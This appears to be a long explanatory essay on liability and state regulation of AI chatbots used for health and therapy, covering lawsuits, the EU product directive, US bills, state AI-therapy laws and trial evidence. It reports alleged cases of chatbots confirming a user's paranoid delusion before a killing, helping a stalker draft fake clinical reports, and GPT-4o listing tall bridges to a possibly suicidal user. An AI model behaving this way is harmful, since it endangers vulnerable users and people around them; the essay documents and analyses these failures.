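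An app's terms of service are weak as a waiver of the user's right to sue. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a Los Angeles hospital had required a patient to give up his right to sue for negligence before it would admit him. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the waiver because patients need hospitals and cannot bargain over the terms. A chatbot company could argue that nobody needs its product, but advertising it as a way to get help with one's health would weaken that argument. Terms of service may be more effective at sending the dispute to private arbitration, where no jury hears it.

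A disclaimer is a much stronger defense against a claim of professional negligence. The hospital in *Kundert*, the case about the baby with meningitis, won partly because it gave a disclaimer in the same phone call as its advice. A company would argue that its chatbot does the same thing when it answers a question and then recommends seeing a doctor.

A disclaimer may also work as a product warning, depending on when the user sees it. Winters alleges that in October 2024 ChatGPT answered a question about numbness in his thigh by suggesting that he consult a healthcare provider. By the following spring, he says, it was giving specific instructions with fewer and fewer reminders to do so, which left a short general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A general notice does little to warn a user who has just read that a particular symptom is harmless.

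ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had recognised the risk of emotional overreliance in its own published safety assessment before Winters was injured. A company that knows people will rely too heavily on its product can't easily argue that one line of small print was enough. Winters also argues that OpenAI could have ended conversations during medical emergencies, since it already did so for requests that infringed copyright. If that is true, a jury may find that no warning was an adequate alternative.

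### Would an app have to warn a potential victim?

Therapists also have duties to people who are not their patients. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The state later narrowed therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against an identifiable victim.

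The duty is an exception, since people normally have no obligation to stop others from committing crimes. The court based it on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A company could argue that it has no such relationship with its users, that its software isn't a therapist, and that no human at the company read the messages.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI come close to testing this. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing in state court. His estate is suing in federal court, where a judge refused in April 2026 to pause the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Adams's estate may not need *Tarasoff*, because it alleges that ChatGPT made Soelberg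 more dangerous, not merely that it failed to stop him, and California lets bystanders sue over defective products.

The other case is closer to *Tarasoff* because it depends on what the company knew. In Edelson PC's *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), an anonymous woman accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, meaning supplying something to a person the supplier should know is likely to cause harm with it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write fake clinical reports about her, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She says OpenAI knew he was dangerous. In April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until at least 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

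That order suggests a narrower duty than the therapist's. A company can suspend an account without revealing what the user wrote, but a therapist has to break a confidence to warn a victim.

A general duty to warn would also be hard to apply at this scale. Suppose ten million users in a month write angrily about someone they know, and 100 of them will attack that person. A detector that catches 80 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would identify 80 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people. Reporting them all to the police would be a terrible policy. Requiring a trained person to review the most serious messages is more reasonable, but once someone at the company has read a threat, the company can no longer claim it was unaware of it.

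### Changing the law on who is liable

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Makers are liable for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm even if they were not at fault, and they cannot exclude this liability by contract. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the user has shown that this is likely.

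The directive may still not cover bad advice. Under its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company would argue that its wrong answers are no different. The comparison is weak because the newspaper printed the same words for everybody, while a chatbot composes its answer from the user's own details, but a court will have to decide.

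US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let users sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. The bill counts financial loss as harm, which could help the tenant who missed her deadline, and it restricts contract terms that take away users' rights.

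Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from suits over errors that happen when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish details of how their systems work and tell professionals about known limits and failures. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill.

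The RISE Act would not protect OpenAI against Winters or Wan's parents, because no professional was involved. It would matter in the first version of the blood-thinner case, where a doctor approved the AI's message. If the developer had made the required disclosures, the patient could sue only the doctor and the clinic. That is reasonable if the doctor had the information and time to catch the mistake. If the disclosure was a long technical document that no busy doctor would read, the bill would shift liability to the doctor, who is least able to fix the system.

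### Should AI engineers have their own malpractice law?

Some legal scholars would instead make AI engineering a profession. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma proposes that engineers be required to hold a licence to build commercial AI systems, and that the profession set technical standards and discipline its members. Engineers would then owe the public a duty that their employers could not override.

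In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi says a malpractice standard suits work when society depends on it and experts reasonably disagree about the right method, because the standard allows for a range of competent practice. He doesn't think AI meets those conditions yet, and for now he favours strict liability. Courts could later apply a malpractice standard to the parts of the work that remain a matter of judgement, and ordinary negligence where experts agree on what to do.

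One objection is that a malpractice standard could leave injured users worse off. If courts deferred to what AI engineers customarily do, as many once deferred to doctors, a company could defend poor testing by showing that its competitors tested just as little. Identifying which of several hundred engineers was responsible for one bad answer is also difficult, and none of them dealt with the user. Licensing could keep out small developers and volunteers, while large companies could easily hire licensed staff.

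Engineers may also lack the authority to decide when a model is released. Winters alleges that Altman took charge of the safety work before the release of GPT-4o, the model Winters used, and cut months of testing to days over the objections of OpenAI's own safety experts. If so, the engineers knew what careful work required but could not insist on it. A licence might have helped by letting them refuse to sign off on the model, as a structural engineer can with a building, but only if the law also barred the company from releasing it without a signature.

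## What do the state laws on AI therapy forbid and allow?

Courts have barely begun to decide whether a chatbot can practise a profession, but several state legislatures have already passed laws on AI in mental health care. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

Five of these laws forbid companies to provide therapy through AI without a professional. The new laws in Colorado and Tennessee forbid companies only from making certain claims about their AI, though Colorado also has strict rules for therapists. Utah, which is not on the list, allows therapy chatbots that meet disclosure and privacy rules.

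### Illinois keeps AI out of the conversation

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, forbids any individual, corporation or other entity from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can therefore fine a company that holds no licence, and it does not have to show that the company's app posed as a human.

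For therapists, most of the Act depends on the meaning of therapeutic communication, which is an exchange in a clinical or professional setting intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental health concerns. Offering reassurance or empathy to a distressed person is enough. AI may help with work that involves no such exchange, such as booking appointments, billing, keeping therapy notes or finding services for a referral. But a therapist may not let AI:

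- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any therapeutic communication;
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The AI may produce recommendations and treatment plans only if a therapist reviews them. It may not talk with the client about her problems or work out how she feels, even under supervision.

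The Act's rule against using AI to detect mental states is hard to reconcile with another provision, which allows AI to analyse anonymised data to track clients' progress. Progress in therapy is largely a change in someone's mental state. The rule also seems to prohibit software that scans clients' messages for signs of suicide risk and alerts the therapist, which is one of the more obviously useful things AI could do in a clinic.

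Before AI assists with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must receive written notice that AI will be used and for what purpose, and must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement, and the client can withdraw consent later. A therapist who types up notes from memory and asks AI to tidy them does not need this consent, although confidentiality law still applies.

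The therapist must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use" connected with the AI. Under this wording, if a note-taking tool records that a client denied suicidal thoughts when she had reported them, and the therapist files the note unread, the therapist could not blame the vendor in a disciplinary hearing. A client's lawyer might argue that the therapist is liable for any AI error, even one that a careful reader would have missed. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the Act never mentions damages and leaves enforcement to a state department.

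The Illinois Act's definition of a "licensed professional" covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors, psychiatric nurses and several others, but excludes physicians. Psychiatrists are physicians, so the four limits on AI do not apply to them, though they do apply to a psychiatric nurse in the same clinic. Because only a "licensed professional" may conduct therapy that anyone offers to the public, a literal reading would also bar psychiatrists in Illinois from offering psychotherapy at all, with or without AI. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that. It probably wanted to leave doctors to the medical practice laws, and a court would presumably read the Act that way.

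The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not apply to religious counselling, peer support, or self-help materials that are not presented as therapy.

### Colorado lets AI speak while the therapist is present

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* is more permissive about conversation. AI may take part in therapeutic communication if the professional, the AI and the client all interact in real time. Reading the exchange afterwards does not meet this requirement, because the definition of "synchronous" expressly excludes it. As in Illinois, AI may draft recommendations and treatment plans if the professional reviews and approves them. The law took effect on 12 August 2026.

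Colorado also counts as support work some tasks whose status is uncertain in Illinois. AI may collect intake questionnaire answers, mood ratings, and records of sleep or medication. Clients must agree in writing before AI records or transcribes a session, and a therapist cannot turn away a client who refuses. The therapist must also give every client written information about the limits on AI at the first contact, presumably even if the therapist never uses AI.

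These rules bind people who may lawfully provide psychotherapy, and the licensing boards can discipline them for breaches. A separate section of Colorado's consumer protection law applies to companies. A company may not suggest that an AI system's output comes from a licensed therapist, has a therapist's endorsement or is equivalent to a therapist's services. It may not claim that the system provides psychotherapy or that users' data has the same protection as what they tell a therapist. This section doesn't stop a company from offering the same conversations under a different description. Colorado's older laws on unlicensed psychotherapy might, but the state would have to make the kind of argument that Pennsylvania is making against Character.AI.

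The ban on suggesting a therapist's endorsement has no exception for real endorsements. A clinic could break the law by truthfully saying that its counsellors had tested and approved a chatbot, so the ban seems hard to defend against a free-speech challenge.

Two exceptions apply to both therapists and companies. The first covers wellness tools, including journaling, coaching, breathing exercises, safety planning and "therapeutic homework". The second covers technology that the FDA has authorised, or has chosen not to regulate actively, for uses that include delivering behavioural health interventions. Under both exceptions, the product must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and must state clearly that it is no substitute for clinical care. The FDA exception therefore excludes an app that the FDA has cleared to treat depression, because depression is a mental health disorder.

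The clause on defective software in Colorado's act gives therapists little protection. It provides that nothing "in this section" makes a therapist liable for defects attributable to the developer or deployer, and it appears only in the consumer protection section. Malpractice claims come from a different body of law, so a client could still sue a therapist who relied on a tool that a careful colleague would have checked. The act's rules for therapists also make them responsible for reviewing AI output. Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), the official summary, describes the clause as if it covered the whole act. Even if it did, the clause would not remove liability that already exists under other law, because it only says that the act creates no new liability for these defects.

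The same clause leaves the liability of developers and deployers for these defects to "applicable consumer protection law". A company could argue that this rules out product liability claims, though the clause doesn't mention them.

### Nevada, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont and Tennessee

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. This clearly covers an app built to deliver a course of therapy, but probably not ChatGPT, even if someone uses it for the same purpose. The bill also forbids companies from claiming, or knowingly programming a system to claim, that the system can provide such care or is a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist.

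Nevada's rule for professionals is stricter than Illinois's. Professionals, including psychiatrists, may use AI for administrative tasks but not in providing care directly to a patient, even if the patient consents. They must also personally check any session notes or records that AI has summarised. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of school counsellors, psychologists or social workers, although staff can use it for paperwork and as allowed by a policy that the state's education department must write.

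Maine's law resembles Illinois's. According to Orrick, therapists must take full responsibility for AI used as support, cannot let it hold therapeutic conversations, and must approve any recommendations it produces. The law exempts approved research and AI interventions authorised by the federal health department, which would probably include those cleared by the FDA, a part of that department. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids Illinois's problem with psychiatrists by putting the rules into seven separate parts of the state's professional licensing laws, apparently including the ones for doctors. It also adds a section to the state's trade laws.

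The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) bans companies from offering therapy without a licensed professional, in almost the same words as the Illinois law. Its rule for professionals is quite different. AI may not interact therapeutically with a client "without an established relationship". A relationship is established when a professional has agreed to diagnose and treat the client and the client has consented. After that, the Act appears to let the AI talk to the client directly, though it still prohibits the AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or determining treatment plans.

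Rhode Island also divides responsibility differently. The therapist is responsible for clinical judgement and "reasonable therapeutic oversight" of how the client uses the system, but not for the vendor's design, algorithms or outputs. In the example of the wrong note about suicidal thoughts, an Illinois therapist is responsible for the note. A Rhode Island therapist could argue that the vendor was responsible for the error, but the client's lawyer would answer that filing the note without reading it was poor clinical judgement.

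If clients mention using an AI app on their own, the therapist may discuss it with them and must monitor their safety. In *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare*, Grady, LaMaster and Hopkins (2026) expect that duty to be hard to carry out because the Act doesn't define adequate monitoring. A therapist who sees a client for an hour a week can't see what the client types into the app between sessions.

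Rhode Island's AI therapy law exempts any AI tool that the FDA has cleared. A state health agency can investigate violations and write rules, but the law sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality. It took effect on passage, in June 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) instead gives January 2027, which is when a separate Rhode Island law on companion chatbots begins.

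The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) bars companies from offering mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Professionals, including physicians, may use AI tools that comply with federal privacy law if they review and approve "any mental health services". They may also prescribe or recommend FDA-authorised digital treatments. The wording leaves unclear whether they must approve a service before the client receives it. An advisory council must report on the subject by 15 January 2027, and the legislature may then clarify the wording.

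Vermont's definition may have another gap. It covers services provided through therapeutic communications "and" therapeutic decisions, and a therapeutic decision is a final determination about diagnosis or treatment. A company could argue that its chatbot provides no mental health service because it only listens and comforts, and never makes such decisions. A judge might well reject this argument because the law's stated purpose is to protect people from psychological harm, but the company could not make this argument at all under Illinois's wording.

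Tennessee's law forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system to advertise or represent that the system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). It does not forbid the system to do a professional's work. The law is important because it includes a private right of action (LexBlog, 2026), which lets individuals sue without waiting for the state to enforce it.

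| State | In force | What companies may not do | May a therapist's chatbot talk with clients? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | Offer AI specifically programmed for care, or claim that AI can provide it | No | Up to $15,000 per violation; board discipline for professionals |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Provide or advertise therapy that no licensed professional conducts | No | Up to $10,000 per violation |
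| Vermont | June 2026 | Provide or advertise services that no mental health professional provides | Yes, if the professional reviews and approves the services | Attorney general; private suits; board discipline |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Provide or advertise therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Yes, with consent and an established relationship | State investigation; no general fine |
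| Tennessee | July 2026 | Claim that AI is, or can act as, a mental health professional | Not addressed | Private suits |
| Maine | July 2026 | Offer or advertise AI therapy without a licensed professional | No | Unfair trade practices law; board discipline |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a therapist | Only while the therapist takes part in real time | Consumer protection law; board discipline |
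| Utah | 2025 | Hide that the chatbot is AI, or sell users' health information | Yes | Fines up to $2,500 per violation; court penalties up to $5,000 |

If Tennessee's law counts as a ban, the list of seven states is too short. Missouri's governor signed House Bill 2372 (Missouri Governor's Office, *Governor Kehoe Signs Healthcare Legislation into Law*), which prohibits advertising AI as able to provide therapy or mental health diagnosis, according to the tracker ungovr (2026). Nebraska has a similar rule for conversational AI, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, instead counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine.

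California could join the stricter group. *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reported in September on a bill by Senator Steve Padilla that would let AI handle administrative work and support clinicians but bar it from practising psychotherapy. The state's existing law, AB 489, only stops AI from posing as a licensed professional.

### Utah's disclosure rules and its affirmative defence

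Utah passed House Bill 452 in March 2025, months before Illinois acted. According to *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026), the law covers chatbots that are built for the kind of confidential conversation a person would have with a therapist and that a reasonable user would believe offer therapy. The chatbot must identify itself as AI before the first use, when a user returns after a week away, and whenever a user asks. The company must label advertisements and may not choose them based on what users type. It also may not sell or share users' health details.

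Section 58-60-118 of the Utah Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, also offers companies an affirmative defence under the licensing laws. Such a defence defeats an otherwise valid claim if the defendant proves certain facts. To qualify, the company has to write a safety policy, file it with the state, keep records of the models and training data it used, and show that it was following the policy at the time of the alleged violation.

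The policy has to describe, among other things, how the company involves licensed therapists in development, responds in real time to acute risks of physical harm, and puts users' safety ahead of profit and engagement. The most demanding item is testing the chatbot, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human.

That comparison would take a lot of data. Suppose one client in 1,000 came to serious harm through something a human therapist said. A company that tested its chatbot on 300 people and found no such harm would learn very little, because a chatbot exactly as risky as the therapist would pass that test about three times in four. The company would need about 3,000 users without a single case to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below one in 1,000. Nobody knows the true figure for human therapists,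 and it probably varies a great deal between clients. The law requires a written testing procedure and compliance with it, but does not define how much evidence is enough.

The defence should not affect a client's suit for compensation. It applies only to an administrative or civil action alleging a violation of either of two subsections of the state's licensing law. One covers unlawful conduct, such as practising without a licence, and the other covers unprofessional conduct. A client who sues over harmful advice usually alleges negligence or a defective product instead.

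The answer is less certain if her lawyer also uses the company's lack of a licence as evidence of carelessness. The company would say that this makes the suit a civil action alleging unlawful conduct. Her lawyer would reply that the defence covers actions "brought under" the licensing provisions, while hers is brought under the ordinary law of negligence. I think her reading is better, but even if the court accepted the company's, she would lose only the part of her case that relies on the missing licence.

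The filed policy could also help her. If the company promised monthly safety reviews and stopped after two, a jury could treat the policy as evidence of what was feasible, much as the jury in *Darling* could consider the hospital's own bylaws. The licensing division can still sue a chatbot company, although a company that proves the defence would win. The section does not recognise any chatbot as a licensed therapist.

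### A chatbot for the hours when the clinic is closed

A clinic gives its clients a chatbot to use at night, and a licensed counsellor reads the transcripts the next morning. At 2 a.m. a client who has panic attacks writes that her heart is racing and she is sure something terrible will happen. The chatbot asks what set off the panic, reassures her that the feeling will pass, and takes her through a technique for questioning frightening thoughts. The counsellor reads the exchange at 8.30 and agrees with all of it.

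This is illegal in Illinois, even though the advice was good, because the chatbot had a therapeutic conversation with a client. Neither her consent nor the counsellor's approval changes that. The chatbot probably also detected her emotional state. The clinic might argue that the counsellor "conducts" the therapy as a whole, so the clinic is not offering therapy without a professional. The department would answer that no professional conducted the conversation at 2 a.m. The self-help exception would not help much either, because the clinic supplied the chatbot as part of her treatment.

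The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the Act doesn't define. If 40 clients each had five conversations with the clinic's chatbot, the maximum would be $400,000 if the department counted clients and $2 million if it counted all 200 conversations. The department has to consider the degree of harm, so it would presumably ask for far less when nobody was hurt.

If the case involved a psychiatrist instead of a counsellor, the four limits on AI would not apply, but the clinic would still have to explain who conducted the therapy.

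The counsellor breaks Colorado's law too, because reading a transcript at 8.30 is not real-time participation. The clinic could comply by having a counsellor join every conversation. If each one lasts 20 minutes, that takes about 67 hours of night work a month, compared with 10 hours to read the transcripts at three minutes each. The counsellor could hold the conversations without the AI in the same 67 hours.

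It could instead limit the chatbot to breathing exercises, journaling and mood ratings, with a notice that it is not a substitute for clinical care. Those uses fall under the wellness exception as long as the chatbot does not diagnose or treat a disorder. But breathing exercises are a common part of treatment for panic attacks, so they could count as treatment for some clients.

Under Colorado's new law, the counsellor who reads the transcripts can face discipline, but a company that offered the same chatbot directly to the client would comply if it avoided the forbidden claims. The state would have to rely on its older licensing laws to stop the company. The client would be less safe with the company's version because nobody would see what she wrote.

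In Utah the clinic can run the chatbot if it follows the disclosure and privacy rules. The counsellor must still meet the ordinary standards of the profession, and could breach them by reading transcripts carelessly. Morning review is not enough to qualify the chatbot's supplier for the affirmative defence. The supplier's policy must include a way to respond in real time to acute physical danger, such as a client writing at 2 a.m. that she has taken an overdose.

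Rhode Island would probably allow the arrangement if the client had consented and the chatbot made no treatment decisions of its own. In Vermont, the arrangement's legality would depend on whether a counsellor can "approve" a conversation after it has ended.

### Changing the label

Most of these laws allow products that help people feel better without claiming to treat them. Without that exception, the laws would also cover meditation recordings and self-help books. But an app company might qualify for the exception just by removing the word "therapy" from its website, without changing its software.

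Illinois's law is particularly easy to avoid by not claiming to offer therapy, because it exempts publicly available self-help materials and educational resources that do not "purport" to offer it. The state can reply that a chatbot holding a personal conversation isn't "materials", and that a company can purport to offer therapy through what its chatbot does as well as through its advertising. These arguments are reasonable, but no court appears to have accepted them yet.

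Colorado's test is whether a product diagnoses or treats a disorder, so a company cannot avoid the law just by relabeling its product. Treatment is hard to prove when a chatbot discusses a user's sadness in much the same words whether or not she has depression. In Nevada, the state would have to prove what the company specifically programmed the system to do, perhaps by using the company's internal instructions to the model. Nevada's self-help exception protects only advertisements and statements about self-help products, so a chatbot specifically programmed to deliver therapy could still be illegal if the company sold it as self-help.

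Utah's definition may be the hardest to avoid, because it depends partly on what a reasonable user would believe. An app that behaves like a therapist would have to follow the rules even if the company relabelled it. Those rules are lighter, though, so the company has less reason to avoid them.

General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the therapy laws, even without being relabelled. OpenAI, for example, does not sell ChatGPT as therapy and did not build it solely for that purpose. The laws therefore apply most clearly to specialised apps and to clinics that employ professionals. But many people discuss their problems with general-purpose chatbots, which have no clinical purpose and involve no therapist.

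Laws on companion chatbots fill part of that gap. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes twelve such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the rest are due to take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, follow a procedure when someone is in crisis, protect minors, and avoid misrepresenting the service as licensed professional care. The state can enforce these requirements without deciding whether a conversation was therapy. Rhode Island's law, for example, will require a referral to a crisis service whenever a user expresses thoughts of suicide, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

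McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have tried to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

### Little sign of enforcement so far

No case under the new therapy statutes appears to be public. Lopopolo's July 2026 survey of six states describes two states taking action against chatbot companies, both under older laws. Texas opened a consumer protection investigation in August 2025 into whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI misleadingly marketed themselves as mental health tools. Pennsylvania sued under its Medical Practice Act over Emilie, a psychiatrist character.

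It is too early to conclude much from this. Five of the seven laws on Ruder's list took effect between June and August 2026, and the Illinois department can investigate for months before it holds a hearing. Some companies and clinics may also have withdrawn or changed products, which would be a success for the laws but would not appear in any list of cases.

The laws differ in how easy they are to enforce. An investigator in Illinois can open an account, describe a depressed mood and record the reply, as an investigator in Pennsylvania did. A therapist's use of AI inside a clinic is harder to discover unless a client or colleague complains. Rhode Island can fine a company for a violation only if the company also breached confidentiality. Vermont and Tennessee depend less on their own officials because private parties can sue, although people have little reason to sue if the chatbot only comforted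 them.

### Could federal law override the states?

When Illinois passed its law, Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists* suggested that it might test the Trump administration's willingness to stop states from regulating AI. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposed legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to win in court. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general pre-emption law, and no court appears to have struck down any of the therapy laws.

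Existing law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the FDA's own. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court applied that rule to a device that had passed the FDA's full approval process. Devices that the FDA clears because they resemble existing ones get much less protection. If the FDA fully approved a chatbot to treat depression, its maker could argue that Illinois and Nevada cannot forbid it. Neither state's law has an exception for FDA-approved products. Rhode Island exempts products that the FDA has cleared, and Vermont allows them if a professional prescribes or recommends them, so a conflict is less likely in those states.

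Companies could also challenge the AI therapy laws on free-speech grounds after *Chiles*, the Colorado talk therapy case, although these laws do not favour one viewpoint over another.

Depending on its wording, a federal law might override state laws written specifically for AI but leave states their long-standing power to license therapists. That might invalidate Illinois's Act but not the state's general ban on unlicensed psychology and counselling. State lawyers would then have to prove, for each chatbot, that a conversation amounted to practising a profession. Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies could continue much as before.

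## Does the evidence on AI therapy support the bans?

A state might ban AI therapy because it doesn't work, or because it works but is dangerous unless a licensed therapist takes part. These reasons need different evidence, because a chatbot that relieves depression may still be unsafe to use alone. Most research so far is about whether chatbots help.

### Do therapy chatbots help?

The best-known trial, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. The researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for four more, and put the other 104 on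 a waiting list.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, users of the chatbot, Therabot, improved by an average of 6.13 points on a 27-point depression questionnaire after four weeks. People on the waiting list improved by 2.63 points, so roughly two-fifths of the users' improvement would probably have happened anyway.

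The effect size for anxiety was 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. For eating concerns, it was 0.82 after four weeks and 0.63 after eight. An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it know they are not being treated. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, compared the results to those of outpatient therapy, but the trial had no group that saw a therapist instead. He and Heinz have since founded a company to bring Therabot to market. In July 2026, Therabot was still in beta testing, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

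A larger 2026 trial did include human therapy. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to a purpose-built chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy, on a 21-point scale. Depression had fallen 1.99 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, but Kai made no difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

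The comparison with therapists is less impressive than it looks because group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety in the study. Kai's advantage on anxiety was 2.15 points over the waiting list and almost the same over group therapy. The lead author is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai (ConsultantLive, 2026).

Only one of these trials tested a general chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, an app built for therapy, with ChatGPT and with no intervention in 147 people who were not in psychiatric treatment. After three weeks, both chatbots had reduced depression scores on the main questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation compared with no intervention, with no significant difference between them. Neither had a significant effect on a second depression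 questionnaire. The pilot was too small to detect modest differences, and it used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Still, its results don't support laws that, like Nevada's, treat an app "specifically programmed" for therapy differently from a general chatbot.

Other trials found no benefit. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* describes a trial of the purpose-built chatbot Wysa among London patients waiting for therapy. Average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 people entered the trial and 30 dropped out, so it could easily have missed a real effect. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports on a trial of 400 people that found no difference in anxiety or depression after 12 months. That chatbot provided maternal health support,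 not therapy.

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The average effect on depression was modest, at 0.21 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is six points, as it was for changes in depression scores in the Therabot trial, the effect is about 1.3 points on a 27-point scale. A stricter calculation did not rule out zero effect on depression, and the effect on anxiety was not statistically significant. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias.

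Other meta-analyses disagree about anxiety, and many of them mix generative chatbots with older scripted ones. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an effect of 0.40 on depression and almost none on anxiety. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students and reports an effect of about 0.4 on both, though from only three or four comparisons each.

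It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier review that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. But *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to describe the Kai trial, reports that the chatbot still had an advantage over group therapy on anxiety at follow-up.

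Some chatbots probably reduce depression slightly in some adults over a few weeks. That is enough to show that AI therapy can work, but regulators can't infer from it what happens when a user is in danger.

### How often do chatbots give unsafe replies?

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues tested how language models respond to serious symptoms. They wrote ten messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. They sent these to GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models after giving the models a summary of good therapeutic practice.

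In one message, the writer was sure they were dead, and none of the models' replies disputed this. In another, someone who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges. GPT-4o's reply expressed sympathy, suggested professional help and then listed tall bridges.

Overall, the models replied appropriately at most 80 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for 16 human therapists. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately to about 45 per cent of the messages about delusions. Five commercial chatbots that people use for therapy did worse overall than GPT-4o, replying appropriately about 50 per cent of the time, although each received only ten messages.

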